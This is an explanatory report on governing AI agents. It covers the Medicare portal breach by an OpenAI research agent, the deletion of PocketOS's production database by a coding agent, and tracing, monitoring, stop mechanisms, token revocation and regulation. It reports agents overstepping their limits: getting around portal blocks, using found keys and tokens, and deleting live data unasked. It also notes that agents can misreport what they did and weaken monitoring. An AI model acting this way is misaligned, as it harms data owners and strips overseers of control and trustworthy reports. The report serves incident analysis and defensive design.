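*UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. In November the FCA published guidance for companies that want to offer agents before the framework is in place. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale. Companies must work out which of these activities need the FCA's permission.

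Until the new rules arrive, a bank can make sure a customer has authorised an agent's purchase by asking her to approve the final amount and seller herself. She may then find it easier to buy something like a pair of shoes without the agent.

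## The Medicare portal breach: monitoring and tracing agents that reach personal data

A shop that uses AP2 receives signed evidence of what an agent may buy, but the operator of an ordinary website usually gets no such evidence and may not realise that a visitor is an agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agency that runs the portal learned of the breach from an email almost 12 weeks later.

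### A research task that ended in a breach

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. In this case, the question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces most of the company's account.

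The agent had trouble finding the answer. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were a clear "no" and the agent found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

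No public account suggests that an outsider manipulated the agent. Like the invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription, it exceeded its authority in order to finish a legitimate task.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
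| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI begins reviewing its earlier runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
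| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |

Many reports date the breach to 18 June, using US time. They also give the delay as 84 days, counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the actual gap was just under 83 days. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and about four more to report it.

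OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people even when the company has only partial information. OpenAI had apparently begun to do so. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before he testified, the company told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

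### What remains uncertain

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and it apologises. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed any credentials, but its statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. It is still unclear what those credentials could have given access to.

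OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and the government says it doesn't believe personal information was involved. This is plausible, since the portal exists to provide aggregate figures, but the public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's own review. The Australian Signals Directorate is helping with a separate forensic investigation. The government also ordered a rapid review of its arrangements for such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the government released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings.

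The government's first description of what happened at three other agencies was probably too reassuring. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' activity there appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible. A public tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau returned configuration details and operational logs. The agents also tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

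It is also uncertain whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore doesn't show that no crime occurred.

### A linked record of each task

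OpenAI could reconstruct the breach because it had kept records of the run, but finding it among its other records was expensive. Around the start of October, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. It has notified more than 100 organisations.

Services Australia was in a worse position. Because the agent had used no account or password, the agency's records could presumably show only anonymous requests to a public website, with nothing to connect them to OpenAI or to a question about skin medicines. Investigators needed OpenAI's records of the task and the agent's actions, as well as the Services Australia server where those actions took effect.

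A trace is the linked record of a task: who asked, which agent acted, what it read, what it did and what changed. OpenAI's guide to agent security starts this chain by tying each task to a person and a running agent. Suppose Anna, a customer, asks a company's support agent where her order is. A trace of her request might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What would be hard to establish without it |
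|---|---|---|
| Requester | Anna, logged in as customer 20418 | For whom the agent was acting |
| Agent | `support-agent`, instance 7, with its model and software versions | Which agent to investigate, and whether an update caused the problem |
| Task | T-581: answer a question about order 7731 | Whether an action had anything to do with the request |
| Authority | Token 63: read Anna's orders and reply to her, until 10:07 | Why the agent had permission |
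| Data read | Delivery status and date of order 7731, from the orders database at 10:02:12 | What could have influenced the agent, and what it could have leaked |
| Action | Send message 9920 to customer 20418; allowed by rule 12 | What the agent tried to do, and which check let it |
| Effect | Mail server accepted message 9920 at 10:02:16 | Whether the action happened, and what changed |

Every entry includes the task number, even entries that a sub-agent or another system wrote. If Ben later complains that a stranger has his address, the company can find every task that read his record, then every message those tasks sent. Without the task number, the company would have to compare timestamps from several systems and guess which entries belong together.

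The record of an action's effect should come from the system where it happened, because an agent can report that it sent a message when it didn't. The May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs. It also warns that an agent can act differently when given the same prompt again, so a company can't reliably recover a missing trace by rerunning the task.

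The guidance also recommends recording the model's reasoning. This can help investigators, but a model's stated reasons don't always accurately explain why it acted. The list of what the agent had read is more reliable evidence, though it shows only what could have influenced the agent.

### When every entry looks legitimate

An attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves log entries under the agent's name. This can delay detection, as shown by a procurement scenario in guidance from the Five Eyes, an alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

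In that scenario, an attacker uses a minor tool to change contracts and approve payments through the agent without setting off any alerts. The company had reviewed the agent's broad permissions only at deployment, and other agents had gradually come to rely on its output.

Compare a genuine payment with one that the attacker caused. The details here are invented, but they fit the scenario:

| Field | Genuine payment | Attacker's payment |
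|---|---|---|
| Agent | `procurement-agent` | `procurement-agent` |
| Permission check | Allowed | Allowed |
| Requester | A buyer, in request 310 | No matching request |
| Data read beforehand | Purchase order and invoice | Output of an outside tool |
| Related changes | None | The agent changed the contract four minutes earlier |

An ordinary access log may contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Investigating the agent's identity would not help either, because the credential is genuine in both. The company needs at least one of the other three rows to notice the fraud.

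Shared accounts cause a simpler version of the problem. If Clara, two colleagues and the invoice agent all use an account called `accounts-payable`, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment. Giving the agent its own identity fixes this, but it would not have exposed the attacker in the procurement scenario, because that agent already had its own identity.

Work that passes through several agents can be just as hard to follow. The guidance describes a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another gathers the information and a third carries it out. Each agent keeps its own log, and none shows which agent made the mistake. The guidance recommends a unified log of everything that passes between agents. It also advises companies to prevent agents from writing to the logs and to require a person's approval before any log is deleted.

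### Watching an agent while it works

A trace is most useful after something has gone wrong. To catch a problem earlier, software or people have to check the trace while the agent is still working. The guidance recommends monitoring with rules or baselines of normal behaviour, and using a second agent to check new tasks against the company's policy.

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance, such as "pause the task after three refused requests" or "alert if the support agent opens more than 50 customer records in an hour". Software can check simple rules in microseconds, before the agent acts. Given the refusals Albanese described, the first rule might have paused the agent before it got into the Medicare portal. But research agents often hit broken links and login pages, so the rule would also have paused a lot of harmless work. A narrower rule would cause fewer false alarms, but rules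 catch only the problems their authors thought of.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the research environments involved. The rule blocks live internet access and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. This prevents an agent from reaching a live server even if no one notices it trying. The same rule wouldn't suit a support agent, which has to work with current orders.

Monitoring software can also look for departures from normal behaviour. It learns, for example, how many records the support agent usually opens and where the agent usually sends data, and raises an alarm when either changes. This can catch problems that nobody anticipated. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute was running tests on OpenAI models when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour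 of detecting it.

This method is usually slower than a fixed rule, because a pattern may take minutes or hours to emerge. It tends to produce false alarms when the work changes for a legitimate reason, such as a product recall that triples the number of customer questions. It is also poor at catching a single harmful action that resembles ordinary work, such as one payment to the wrong account among hundreds of correct ones.

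A second model can read the trace and check whether the agent's actions fit the request. Even without a rule about it, the model might have flagged that running commands on a government server had little to do with looking up published statistics. A review typically takes seconds, so a company could make the agent wait for one before risky actions and review the rest afterwards. The extra model calls cost money, and the model may flag unusual but legitimate work. Like the oversight agents that Meta is researching, it can also be misled by a prompt injection in the material it reviews.

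OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and paged staff for an urgent review. It is easier to detect an incident the company has already studied than one it hasn't foreseen. Every kind of monitoring has gaps, and agents have sometimes weakened it.

The Five Eyes guidance gives no false-alarm rates for any of these methods. A company has to measure them on its own agents, and even a rate that sounds low can be a problem when misuse is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, of which ten involve a leak or some other misuse. A monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks:

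real alarms = 10 × 90% = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would see about 111 false alarms for every real one. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours a month, and staff would probably start dismissing them without looking, much as Clara approved payments out of habit.

The company could do better by using the monitor only where misuse is more likely. Suppose 5,000 of the tasks both read personal data and send something outside the company, and all ten cases of misuse are among them. The same monitor would then raise nine real alarms and about 50 false ones. Roughly 15% of the alarms would be real, and reviewing all of the alarms would take five hours. But the monitor would no longer catch misuse in the other 95,000 tasks, so the company would still want some simple fixed rules for those.

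The Singapore government's voluntary framework for agents, published in January 2026, similarly recommends that organisations decide what they are monitoring for before they decide what to log. It recommends that they give priority to high-risk actions such as payments and database changes, set alert thresholds, and plan a response to each type of alert.

### Keeping useful logs without copying the customer database

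Detailed traces create a privacy risk. The Five Eyes guidance recommends recording users' prompts and the agent's tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions and actions. For a support agent that reads thousands of customer records, a complete log would be a second copy of much of the customer database. Someone who couldn't get into the database might be able to steal the log instead.

Data-protection law in the UK and the EU requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. They also must not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Security is a legitimate reason to keep logs, but it doesn't justify keeping all of them indefinitely.

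The Medicare case shows that deleting logs quickly is risky too. OpenAI found the breach almost eight weeks after it happened, and might never have found it if the company had deleted its records after 30 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing runs going back to November 2025. It is easier to justify keeping records of research runs than a support agent's logs, because the research records probably contain much less information about customers.

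A company can reduce the conflict by treating parts of the trace differently. One reasonable arrangement for the support agent would be:

| Part of the trace | How to store it | When to delete it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task number, agent, tool, decision and time | In full | After a year | Security staff and the agent's operators |
| Customer's identity | As a code, with the key to the codes stored separately | After a year | Security staff investigating a particular case |
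| Text of prompts, records and replies | Encrypted, with card numbers and health details masked | After 30 days, unless an investigation needs it | Two named investigators |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | Not at all; the trace contains only a token's reference number | Not applicable | Nobody |

If the company discovers a leak after two months, it can still tell which customers' records the agent read and where it sent messages. It may no longer have the exact text, so it might have to warn some customers whose data didn't leak. Keeping the text longer would avoid this but expose more people if somebody stole the log. A company that usually takes more than 30 days to detect problems should probably extend the retention period or improve its monitoring.

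Codes have to be hard to reverse. If the company replaced each phone number with its hash, someone who stole the log could calculate the hash of every possible number and look for matches. A secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key isn't stored with the log. The coded records are still personal data, because the company can link them back to people.

Logs also contain information about staff. A trace of everything Clara asks the invoice agent could show her manager how quickly she works and which tasks she finds difficult. If the company collected the trace to investigate fraud, it shouldn't quietly start using it to assess her performance. The system should record who opens the logs and why, and no one should be able to erase records of their own actions.

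### Data-protection duties and reporting deadlines

In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), stressed that organisations remain responsible for complying with data-protection law when they develop or use agents. It also warned against defining an agent's purpose too broadly or letting it process more personal data than its task needs. "Handle customer service" would be too broad a purpose, because it could justify access to almost anything about Anna. A narrower purpose, such as "answer questions about deliveries", gives the company a basis for refusing the agent access to her payment history, and gives a monitor something to check the agent's actions against.

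Guidance from Spain's data-protection authority also calls for organisations to control what agents keep in memory. Deleting a log entry about Anna isn't enough if her details remain in a memory file that the support agent reads in later sessions. The authority has since received its first notification of a data breach attributed to an agent.

In the EU and the UK, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These duties apply even if nobody attacked the system. If the support agent emails Anna's address to Ben by mistake, the company has disclosed personal data without authority, even though the agent had permission to read the address and send the email.

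A good trace makes these duties much easier to meet. The company has to estimate how many people the breach affects and what kinds of data it involves. With the task numbers in Anna's example, this estimate could take minutes. Otherwise the company might spend the 72 hours searching separate logs, or have to tell the regulator that it doesn't yet know.

Organisations in Australia also face a deadline, but the 30 days are for assessing a suspected breach rather than reporting it. Services Australia has often missed this deadline, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, which covers a report by the national auditor. From July 2019 to June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

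Rules about personal data may not have required anyone to report the Medicare breach, since there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal data. OpenAI's voluntary reporting system didn't produce a quick disclosure either. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company released a framework for publishing such incidents six days after it emailed the agency. Cases involving a third party go on a "Slow Track", and none of the first six published reports appeared to mention Medicare.

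The Australian government now plans to fill this gap. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds that there will be "significant penalties". The review makes the weaker recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Legislation is due in 2027, and OpenAI supports mandatory reporting.

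Government agencies would also have to handle the reports better. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes. The news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

If Australia had required companies to report AI incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to report the breach almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover the breach.

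## Stopping an agent: a production database deleted in seconds

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. In April 2026, a small company discovered within minutes that a coding agent had deleted its production database, but the deletion had taken nine seconds, so it was too late to stop the agent.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatched credential while working in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing). In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, writes that the agent decided by itself to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a request to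 delete the volume, which contained the live data.

A sponsored post by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, gives a version of this story without names. In it, an agent found a token during a routine task, assumed what the token covered, and wiped a production database and its backups in seconds, all of which matches Crane's account. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Nobody had attacked the company or planted an instruction.

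After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed. In its post, QA wrongly says the agent admitted this "in its own logs". Such an explanation is weak evidence of why a model acted, but Crane and Railway agree on the exact command that deleted the data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Another Railway customer deletes the wrong production volume with the same type of request, and Railway says the loss is permanent |
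| 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes PocketOS's volume; Crane contacts Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes |
| 25 April | Rental businesses have no records of the customers arriving to collect cars; PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup |
| 27 April | Railway tells Crane it has recovered the data |
| 1 May | Railway announces that deletions through its API now take 48 hours to become final |

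### A token for managing web addresses

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. The token had account scope, Railway's broadest, which covers every project in every workspace the user belongs to.

Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to one environment, so Crane's complaint that every Railway token is effectively unrestricted is too strong. A token that worked only in staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But these options restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production, so it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

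Railway also had no confirmation step for such requests, and its API, the interface that other programs use, carried out any request with a valid token. In August 2025, Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour period in which customers could restore a deleted volume, but only for deletions made through the dashboard.

Railway had reason to know about this gap. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume through the API. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The customer doesn't mention an agent, and a person could easily make the same mistake.

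PocketOS's own safeguard was a set of rules in the agent's prompt, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Crane now calls such rules advisory. Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion shouldn't have been possible because the company had "evals" (automated tests) for this. Railway does test its own agent, which presents destructive changes for review, but Cursor's agent called the API directly. Cursor and Anthropic had not commented when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

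### Which stop mechanisms would have been fast enough

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was watching the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. Someone who watches an agent needs time to understand what it is doing and find the right button. Other ways to stop it would have had different chances:

| Mechanism | What it would have done | Would it have been in time? |
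|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action beforehand | Railway rejects the request because the token doesn't permit deletions | Yes |
| Delay irreversible changes | Railway takes the volume out of service but keeps the data for 48 hours | Yes, because Crane noticed within minutes |
| Pause the task | The harness holds the agent's next step | Only if software had paused it automatically, for example when it picked up an unrelated token |
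| End the agent's process | The program stops, but Railway still carries out any request it has received | Only before the agent sent the request |
| Revoke the token | Railway rejects any later request | Only before the request; afterwards it could have protected other volumes |
| Block at the receiving service | Railway freezes all deletions for the account | Only if the block was already in place or started automatically |

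The first two mechanisms work without anyone having to react. A refusal is the safest, but it works only if the check covers the route the agent uses. This agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose command-line program, so a check that covered only Railway's MCP tools would have missed it. An agent with access to a command line can also look for another token, as this one did, so it is hard to accept Abdelwahab's claim that the limited set of tools on Railway's own MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. QA's post also describes a controlled test in which an agent took credentials from a system's memory after its operators had denied it access to them.

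Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. An agent can type a volume's name, so the first suggestion doesn't meet his requirement. Approval by text message would probably have prevented the deletion, but it would also interrupt every script that deletes old volumes at night.

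Railway chose the delay instead. Since Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), scripts can still delete data through the API, but customers have 48 hours to undo the deletion, the same as for one made through the dashboard. The delay protects the data only if the agent can't order an immediate permanent deletion and someone notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, but a company might take much longer to notice that a rarely opened archive is gone.

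QA's post argues that companies should measure their security by how fast they can revoke access, and that they should be able to end sessions and replace credentials within minutes. This would help against an agent that does harm gradually, but it would have been too slow at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the production database in seconds.

Staff also have to know what each control stops. In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addition to its technical standard for government AI that lets authorised staff pause or stop an agent. The agency also calls for minimum technical requirements for kill switches and a clear link between each switch and an operational control. Without that link, staff might end an agent's process and assume they had also cancelled its access.

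### Why a revoked token may keep working

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work that has already started.

Suppose Clara withdraws the invoice agent's access at 10:00. The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent. But the payments service usually checks a token's signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast and lets payments continue if the authorisation server is down. But the token doesn't change when Clara withdraws access, so if the agent received a one-hour token at 9:59, the payments service could accept it until 10:59.

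The length of this gap depends on whichever comes first:

time a revoked token still works = the shorter of (time until it expires) and (time until the service learns of the revocation)

A company can shorten the first of these by issuing tokens that last only five minutes. The agent then has to renew its token often, so an outage at the authorisation server would stop all the agent's work within five minutes.

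The payments service can detect a revoked token almost immediately by checking the token with the authorisation server before each payment, which OAuth calls token introspection. This adds a step to every payment. Some services avoid the extra step by saving the result and reusing it for a while, but a revoked token then keeps working until the next check.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), services subscribe to security signals from the authorisation server. When a session ends early, a credential changes or the risk level rises, the server sends them a signed message. The payments service can then reject the agent's token before it expires. A signal can arrive within seconds, so in this example it might close a gap of almost an hour.

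CAEP doesn't guarantee this, though. The payments service has to subscribe, match the message to the right token and decide how to respond. A message can also get lost or arrive late, so short-lived tokens are still useful as a fallback. The message should identify the agent's session as well as Clara, because if it identified only Clara, the service might lock her out too.

Delegation creates more tokens to revoke. If the invoice agent exchanged its token for a sub-agent's token at 9:59, revoking the first does not necessarily cancel the second. The authorisation server needs a record of which tokens came from which grant so that it can revoke them together. No token should expire later than the one it came from. Otherwise, a chain of exchanges could extend the agent's access well beyond the original hour.

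Faster signals would not have saved PocketOS's data. Railway both issued and checked the token, so revoking it would not have required notifying another company. But the token was long-lived, and nobody had a reason to revoke it before the agent used it.

### Sub-agents and queued jobs

Work that an agent has started can also continue after someone stops the agent. The invoice agent might put 20 payments in a queue for another program to send overnight. If Clara stops the agent at six in the evening, that program can still send all 20. It probably has its own credential, so revoking the agent's token wouldn't stop it. Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and automatic retries can continue in the same way.

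Ending the agent's process might not stop the agent. Companies often run software that restarts any program that crashes, and many harnesses save a task's progress so it can resume. Unless someone also cancels the task, the agent may start again where it left off.

To prevent this, the company should keep the task's status outside the agent. Every queued payment would include the task number, and the program that sends the payment would check just before paying that the task was still active. DelegateGuard makes a similar check for sub-agents before each action.

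Another solution is a lease, which is permission that ends unless somebody renews it. If a sub-agent's permission lasts 30 seconds and only its parent can renew it, the sub-agent loses its authority within 30 seconds of the parent stopping. This works even if no stop message gets through. But a one-minute network fault would also stop healthy sub-agents, perhaps halfway through a task.

OpenAI recommends checking that delegated work has stopped, and rehearsing the response before giving agents much autonomy. A useful drill for the invoice agent would be to start a task with queued test payments, stop it, and see whether any payments arrive afterwards.

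### How much an agent can do before it stops

The damage before a stop takes effect has a simple upper limit:

loss ≤ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce) + actions already under way

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send five wrong payments of £200 every minute, or £1,000 a minute. Monitoring takes three minutes to raise an alarm, Clara takes one minute to decide it's genuine, and the stop takes another minute to reach the payments service. The company loses up to £5,000, plus any payments the service has accepted but not yet completed.

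| Arrangement | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes to stop | 5 × £1,000 | £5,000 |
| The same, with two more payments already under way | £5,000 + (2 × £200) | £5,400 |
| The service accepts a revoked token for another 55 minutes | 60 × £1,000 | £60,000 |
| A total limit of £1,000 | The first five payments use it up | £1,000 |

The total limit stops the agent's payments after the first minute, even if nobody notices the fault for a week. The limit has to count each payment before it goes out, as AGATE's ledger does. A daily limit would be weaker, since the agent could lose another £1,000 the next day.

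The first three rows also assume that the agent can't speed up. That holds if software enforces the limit of five payments a minute. If five a minute is only the agent's usual pace, a faulty agent might send hundreds. Even an enforced limit can let slightly more through around a reset, as with Stripe's daily limits. If the limit resets at the start of each clock minute, a five-minute period can include payments from six different clock minutes, for a total of £6,000.

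The company can use the calculation to decide what to improve. Better monitoring might save two minutes, or £2,000. An automatic pause could also save the minute Clara needs to decide, but it would sometimes interrupt genuine payments. OpenAI suggests automating only limited responses that the company has approved in advance. Pausing payments for ten minutes is a good candidate, because a false alarm would do very little harm.

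Almost all of PocketOS's loss came from the last term of the formula. A single request deleted everything, and it was under way before anyone could detect it. The company needed a limit on how much one request could destroy, because a limit of five deletions a minute would not have helped.

### Getting data and money back

*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

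Crane couldn't restore a recent backup himself and had to wait three days for Railway. He says Railway stored its volume backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says the request also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

A backup is therefore much safer in a different place and under a different credential that the agent never receives. It may even make sense to keep the backup with another company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost all its data on Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with a third party. Google's copies in different regions did not prevent the loss.

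Restoring an old backup can also create new problems. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the three-month-old copy, but the payment company Stripe still had their records and continued to bill them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. After Railway recovered the newer data, PocketOS presumably still had to combine it with the bookings its customers had made since the deletion.

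The 48-hour delay, known as soft deletion, doesn't cover every way to lose data, although Abdelwahab writes that this kind of incident can't happen again. In *Production Data Loss*, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026) describes losing data in May while replacing a volume, and learning that the restoration period covers deleting a volume but not wiping its contents. The customer in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* lost data through a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. Railway first answered that it could do nothing without the customer's own backups, and the customer objected that Railway had just written about its disaster copies. An agent with access to a database can run the same command, so the company needs backups of the data as well as a delay on deleting the volume.

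Once a bank has sent a payment, the company can't undo it by restoring an earlier version of the bank's records. It can only make a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, if the invoice agent pays a bill twice, the company can ask the supplier for a refund or deduct the extra payment from the next bill.

For a longer task, the company can plan a compensating action for each step. An agent that books a delivery, charges a customer and sends a confirmation might have to send a correction, refund the charge and then cancel the delivery. If the refund fails, the harness must be able to retry it without refunding the customer twice. These actions rarely undo everything. The customer has still received two confusing emails, the delivery company may charge a cancellation fee, and a fraudster won't return a payment.

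None of these methods work for disclosed data. If the support agent emails Anna's home address to Ben, the company can ask him to delete it, but it can't find every copy or make him forget it. Stolen access tokens, like those in the Supabase demonstration, are a partial exception because revoking them makes them useless, though the attacker may already have used them to read data. For personal data, the company should put most of its effort into preventing disclosure. A short delay on outgoing messages would help here too, because staff could cancel an email before it was sent.

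### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, it creates an account in the new system and then closes the old account. If someone stops it between these steps, the customer may get two bills, or none if the agent closes the old account first.

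The harness could offer two kinds of stop. An orderly stop would let the agent finish with the current customer but not start another. An emergency stop would cut off its access at once and list any unfinished work for a person to repair. A sensible default might be to try the orderly stop first and switch to the emergency one after 30 seconds. If the agent were sending money to a fraudster, staff should use the emergency stop immediately.

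Blocking too much can also harm people who have nothing to do with the agent. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a hosting company, and took the whole company offline. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem. Staff may not know how narrow that can be in the first minutes of an incident, so they might reasonably block more than necessary and restore access as they learn more.

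A similar choice arises when a safety check stops working. A check that fails closed refuses every action until it recovers. This is usually right for the invoice agent, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. But if an agent sorts a clinic's incoming messages by urgency, and a fault in its monitor stops it, the messages wait unread and a patient with a serious symptom may not get an answer in time. Sending all the messages to staff unsorted would be safer.

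The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and that systems keep some functions running if others fail. It also tells organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. These recommendations can conflict, as they do at the clinic, so the company has to decide what a safe stop would be for each task, and should do so before anything goes wrong.

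### The kill function for algorithmic traders

Financial markets dealt with fast automated mistakes long before language models. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

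The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one algorithm.

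The regulation also requires controls besides the kill function. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders before sending them. They also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns the strategy back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill function. Together, these rules reduce almost every term in the formula for the maximum loss.

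Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. A firm that has bought shares and then cancels its order to sell them still owns the shares, and their price may fall. Its emergency plans must therefore cover outstanding orders and positions as well as shutting the algorithm down.

EU law defines algorithmic trading by what the software does, so these rules would cover any agent that decides the price or timing of an investment firm's orders with little human involvement. They would not cover the invoice agent, but its owner could still copy the idea by building a single control that cancels every payment the bank hasn't yet made, and by recording which task each payment belongs to.

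### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers many more industries but is less specific about how to stop a system. Its strictest rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Companies that use the system must also monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

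These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Steptoe explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the articles on logging and oversight. National Law Review reports that the change took effect on 27 July.

| | Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | EU AI Act's high-risk rules |
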